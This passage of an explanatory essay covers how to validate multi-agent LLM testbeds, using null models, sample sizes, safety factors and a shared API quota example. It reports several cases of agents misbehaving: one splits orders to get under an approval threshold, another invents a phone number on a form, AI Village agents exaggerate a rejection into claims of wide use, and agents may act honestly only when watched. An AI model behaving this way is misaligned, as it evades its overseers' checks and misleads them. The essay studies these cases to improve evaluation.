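Researchers can check whether interaction matters by using a null model, which replaces the agents with simple programs that make each choice as often as the agents did but ignore one another. If the collective pattern stays the same, interaction isn't needed to explain it. Researchers should decide beforehand how similar the two results must be to count as the same, because failing to find a difference in a few noisy runs doesn't show that there isn't one.

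In the all-Claude town, for example, agents voted in favour 98% of the time, and the average proposal received 5.7 votes. If each agent had voted independently at that rate, about 89% of proposals (0.98^5.7) would have passed unanimously. Frequent unanimity would therefore not be evidence that the agents had persuaded each other.

A matching average is also weak evidence that a testbed is valid. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) warns that a model can reproduce how a group behaves over time and still be inadequate for explaining what causes that behavior or designing an intervention. Suppose two groups of ten agents both cooperate 50% of the time on average. In the first, five agents always cooperate and five never do. In the second, all ten alternate between cooperating and defecting. A rule that suspends any agent after its first defection would remove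 half of the first group and all of the second.

Ecologists have a method for this problem called pattern-oriented modelling, which Grimm, Revilla and colleagues (2005) set out in *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems*. It requires a model to reproduce several patterns at once, at different scales, since many wrong models can reproduce any single one. *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model* gives the example of small mammals whose numbers rise and fall in cycles. The cycles alone usually don't reveal their cause, so it helps to look at how they vary with weather, latitude and type of predator, and at how the animals behave when crowded.

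The same method could help explain why most posts on Moltbook went to the "general" community. If agents copied this choice from the example code, new agents should post there from their first day, and changing the example should quickly change where new agents post. If they learned it from each other, new agents should start with more varied choices and gradually converge.

*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* argues that this method is harder to use with LLM agents. In an ordinary simulation, researchers can write down several candidate rules and reject those that produce the wrong patterns, but a language model's decision rule is hidden in its weights. This is a serious problem if the model stands in for a person, but less serious if the target runs on the same model, because the testbed and the target then share the hidden rule. Researchers still have to check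 that the prompts, incentives, tools and partners are similar enough to produce the same behaviour.

### Scores, competence and sample size

Criterion 4 matters even when one company owns all the agents. Reid and colleagues describe an imaginary retailer with two agents, one meant to keep products in stock and the other to reduce the money tied up in unsold goods. The second agent starts requiring approval for any order above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The retailer loses its bulk discounts and ends up with random shortages, but both agents meet their targets, so a test that scored each agent on its own target would miss the problem.

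For criterion 3, researchers can tell the agents to cooperate and see whether they are able to, as in the Cleanup experiments with GPT-6-Luna. Tests of disposition need more realistic settings than tests of ability, because an agent that behaves honestly when it knows that researchers are watching may not do so otherwise. Completing a difficult task shows ability whether or not the agent knew it was in a test.

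For criterion 7, the sample size is the number of separate runs, not agents, and very few runs can make a test almost useless. In one follow-up, Zheng and colleagues compared three runs with three others. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so even if every run in one group scored higher than every run in the other, an exact two-sided test would give p = 2/20 = 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

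### Checking predictions outside the testbed

Criterion 8 takes researchers out of the testbed. One way to do this is an open-world evaluation, which Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They use five features to recognise one:

- It usually takes place in a real setting, with live users or services.
- The task would take a person days or weeks.
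- There are only a few tasks.
- People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test.
- Researchers study the agent's logs in detail instead of relying on one score.

No single feature is essential. In their first such test, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on that work and most of the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had made a decision. The agent needed one avoidable intervention, when it couldn't find credentials it had already received.

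The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for one. A score based on whether Apple approved the app would have missed this.

The experiment is good evidence that an agent could publish a simple app with very little help. It can't show how often agents would succeed, and Kapoor and colleagues say that such evaluations can't cleanly rank models, since results may vary more between runs than between agents. They recommend stating what the test measures, recording every intervention, publishing the logs, monitoring the agent as it works, doing trial runs and reporting the cost. All of this would be good practice for multi-agent testbeds too.

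Their experiment had only one main agent, so we can learn little about groups from it. The AI Village, where 27 agents share a chat and pursue goals that last one to three weeks, is closer to an agent society. In one project, agents built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that Heifer International sent a polite rejection, probably automated. The agents recorded this reply as a sign that the tool was useful, and by the end of the campaign they were telling others that Heifer's teams used it to check over 100 million people.

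Kozobarich argues that many failures in the Village arise from agents working as a group, so that better models alone won't fix them. The Heifer story fits this argument, since agents kept building on an incorrect record. But the Village has no comparison in which a single agent does the same project with the same kind of memory, and that agent might have exaggerated just as much.

Reid and colleagues recommend moving from simulation to deployment in four stages: simple simulations, an isolated copy of the real system, a limited pilot, and full deployment with monitoring. A company can use each stage to predict the results of the next. If the isolated copy suggests that 2% of orders will fail and 10% fail in the pilot, the company learns that its testbed is misleading before most customers are affected. Reid and colleagues warn that a pilot can also mislead, because people usually supervise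 it more closely than a full deployment and may fix coordination problems that would appear later.

In its call for proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for testbeds that are scalable, realistic, externally valid, secure and reproducible. For external validity, it wants a principled account of the deployment conditions under which people should and shouldn't trust a testbed's conclusions. It also invites work on using data from real deployments to check external validity.

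Some of these requirements conflict. Large groups of frontier models are expensive, so the foundation suggests that smaller models trained to imitate them could substitute for them. But a change that lowers one model's cooperation by 76 points can have almost no effect on another, so researchers can't assume that a substitute will respond like the original. They could first compare the two in small groups, across several prompts and partners, and use the substitute in large groups only if it responds to changes in the same way.

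### Multiplying by a safety factor

Engineers often design a structure to carry several times the load they expect. Reid and colleagues propose something similar for simulations. If a failure occurs at rate p in a simulation, they multiply it by a safety factor n to estimate its rate in deployment:

estimated rate = p × n.

The factor should be small for a well-validated simulation of a simple environment and large for a complex one. Using the formula is better than treating the simulated rate as the real one, but it has problems at both ends of the scale.

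Suppose there are no failures in 100 runs. Then p is 0, and the estimate is 0 whether the factor is 5 or 5,000. Yet if the true failure rate in the simulation were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 100 runs. The 95% upper bound on the rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%.

Applying the factor to this 3% upper bound makes more sense. With a factor of 5, the result is 15% instead of 0%. Even a 3% failure rate can be high: if each run represents a week of operation and the weeks are independent, it would mean a 79% chance of at least one failure within a year. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

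Multiplying a simulated rate of 0.3 by 5 gives 1.5, which can't be a probability. One solution is to multiply the odds instead. A probability of 0.3 has odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 5 gives 2.14, which converts back to a probability of 2.14/3.14, or about 0.68.

This fixes the arithmetic but doesn't establish which factor to use. The best basis for choosing one would be earlier comparisons between simulated and deployed rates for the same kind of failure, but few companies will have many of these. No factor can correct for a cause that the simulation leaves out. Simulated agents without a payment tool, for example, will never overpay anyone, even in 3,000 runs.

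Reid and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn against treating an absence of failures as evidence of safety, and recommend deliberately adding faulty agents, broken tools or conflicting instructions to find rare failures. This is a much better use of the budget than thousands of ordinary runs. But the resulting failure rate applies only to those conditions, so the company would also need to know how often such conditions arise in practice.

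### An example: a shared API quota

An API lets one program send requests to another, and a quota limits how many requests it can send in a given period. None of the eight cases tested a shared API quota, so the company with several thousand agents has to consider how far those cases' results apply before taking reassurance from a claim that "LLM agents will sustain a shared API quota".

**Claim and target.** The original claim leaves out which agents it covers, what the quota is and how often the result should hold. The company could test this version (all numbers are invented): "On at least 95% of working days, 3,000 agents belonging to 20 customers will complete their urgent tasks without using up a shared daily quota of one million requests." This is a rate claim, so all eight criteria apply.

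**Same cause.** The closest evidence seems to be the shared lake in GovSim, but a lake and a request quota recover differently. The fish left in the lake determine how many there will be next month, whereas a quota that resets every morning returns to one million requests regardless of how many the agents sent the day before. GovSim therefore exaggerates how long the damage would last. It also gives agents a stronger reason to hold back, because an agent that empties the lake destroys its own future catch, while one that uses up the quota loses only the rest of the day. The comparison would be closer if the provider cut the quota after heavy use.

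The company should also check whether restraint affects the outcome. If the agents need 250 requests each on a typical day, they send 750,000 in total, and the quota lasts without anyone trying to save it. To test for this, the company could run a null model that replaces the agents with scripts that send requests at the same average rate and ignore the remaining quota. If the quota lasts just as often, its size is enough to explain the outcome.

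**Competence.** To save quota, agents need a tool that shows how much is left, and they need to be able to estimate how much their own work will use. The company can test this by telling a few agents to save requests and checking whether they succeed.

Agents that do nothing all day will preserve the quota perfectly, so the score should include completed work. It should also be reported separately for each customer, because one customer's agents could take most of the quota every morning while the average looks fine.

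**Wording and models.** Most of the models that emptied a lake managed to share household chores, although the underlying game was the same. The company should test the prompts its customers use, including those that tell an agent to finish as fast as possible, on every model its agents run on.

**Partners and group size.** A test with ten agents from one customer leaves out competition between customers. As the company adds agents to the test, it should keep the share of heavy users fixed.

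An independent run here is a whole simulated day with all the agents, starting from fresh memories. If the quota lasts in every run, the company needs 59 runs to be 95% confident that the true success rate is at least 95%, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. If the quota runs out in one run, the company needs 93 runs.

**Prediction.** Before a pilot, the company should write down its predictions, such as how often the quota will run out, at what time of day, and what share of requests the busiest tenth of agents will send. A simulation that gets all three right is much more credible than one that gets only the first. The pilot should include several customers, or it will again leave out the competition.

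*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* gives a similar example, in which farmers share water under legal limits. Ordinary code calculates how much water a crop needs and blocks illegal withdrawals, while a language model estimates the farmer's attitudes. The paper warns of "physics washing", in which the precision of the physical model gives the behavioural part undeserved credibility. In the same way, a simulator that counts every request exactly could look rigorous even though its counts are only as good as its assumptions about how many requests agents try to send. The company can check those assumptions against its own server logs.

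On the audit card's scale, the company's version of the claim is inconclusive until someone runs these tests. The broader claim that LLM agents sustain shared resources is implementation-sensitive, as the change from fish to chores showed. The company could also avoid much of the problem by giving each customer a fixed share of the quota and enforcing it in code, though a customer's own agents could still compete for that share.

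### Three objections to these standards

The audit card is used to check whether a particular claim survives changes that shouldn't matter to it. It doesn't require that results never change, so it can be applied even though every method is sensitive to its details. Surveys depend on the wording of questions, for example, and ordinary simulations depend on their starting conditions. Ye and colleagues accept this, but rightly point out that other fields have developed routines for dealing with it, such as repeating an analysis under many reasonable choices, while researchers who use LLM agents are only starting to.

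Cost is a more serious objection. TRAILS has 13 dimensions, so even with only two options for each, there are 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations, and 30 runs of each would take 245,760 runs. Changing one dimension at a time needs only 14 versions, or 420 runs, but it misses effects that appear only when two choices change together. Even 420 runs would be too many for a town that costs thousands of dollars to simulate once.

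Ye and colleagues respond that researchers should match the audit to the claim. They should start with the choices closest to the supposed cause, try several alternatives for each, and test several model families before they generalise about LLM agents. Researchers can also use a different wording in each of thirty runs, which takes about as much compute as repeating one wording thirty times. This may not reveal which wording matters, but it shows whether the conclusion depends on a single prompt. If even this takes too much compute, researchers can make a smaller claim. A claim that something can happen may need only one run.

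Researchers can make a simulation cheaper by using fewer agents or replacing model calls with fixed rules, but *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* points out that these changes can alter the behaviour under study.

The third objection is that simulations should only generate hypotheses, since no audit can turn LLM agents into people. Ye and colleagues reply that researchers already use these simulations to evaluate policies, and that such uses need the strictest audits. This explains why audits matter when simulations are used this way, but it doesn't justify using them this way. For claims about people, the objection is largely right. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* comes close to accepting it. The paper supports using LLM agents in games and, with conditions, for exploring ideas, but it says current methods don't support precise predictions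 about people. It allows research on causes only with hybrid simulations whose behaviour researchers check against human data at several levels.

The objection is much weaker when the claim is about LLM agents. A test with the company's own models, prompts and tools runs the same kind of system that the company will deploy. It can directly confirm that a failure is possible and measure what makes it more likely under the test conditions. It still can't establish how often the failure will happen among real customers, because the company doesn't control their requests or the other agents they bring.
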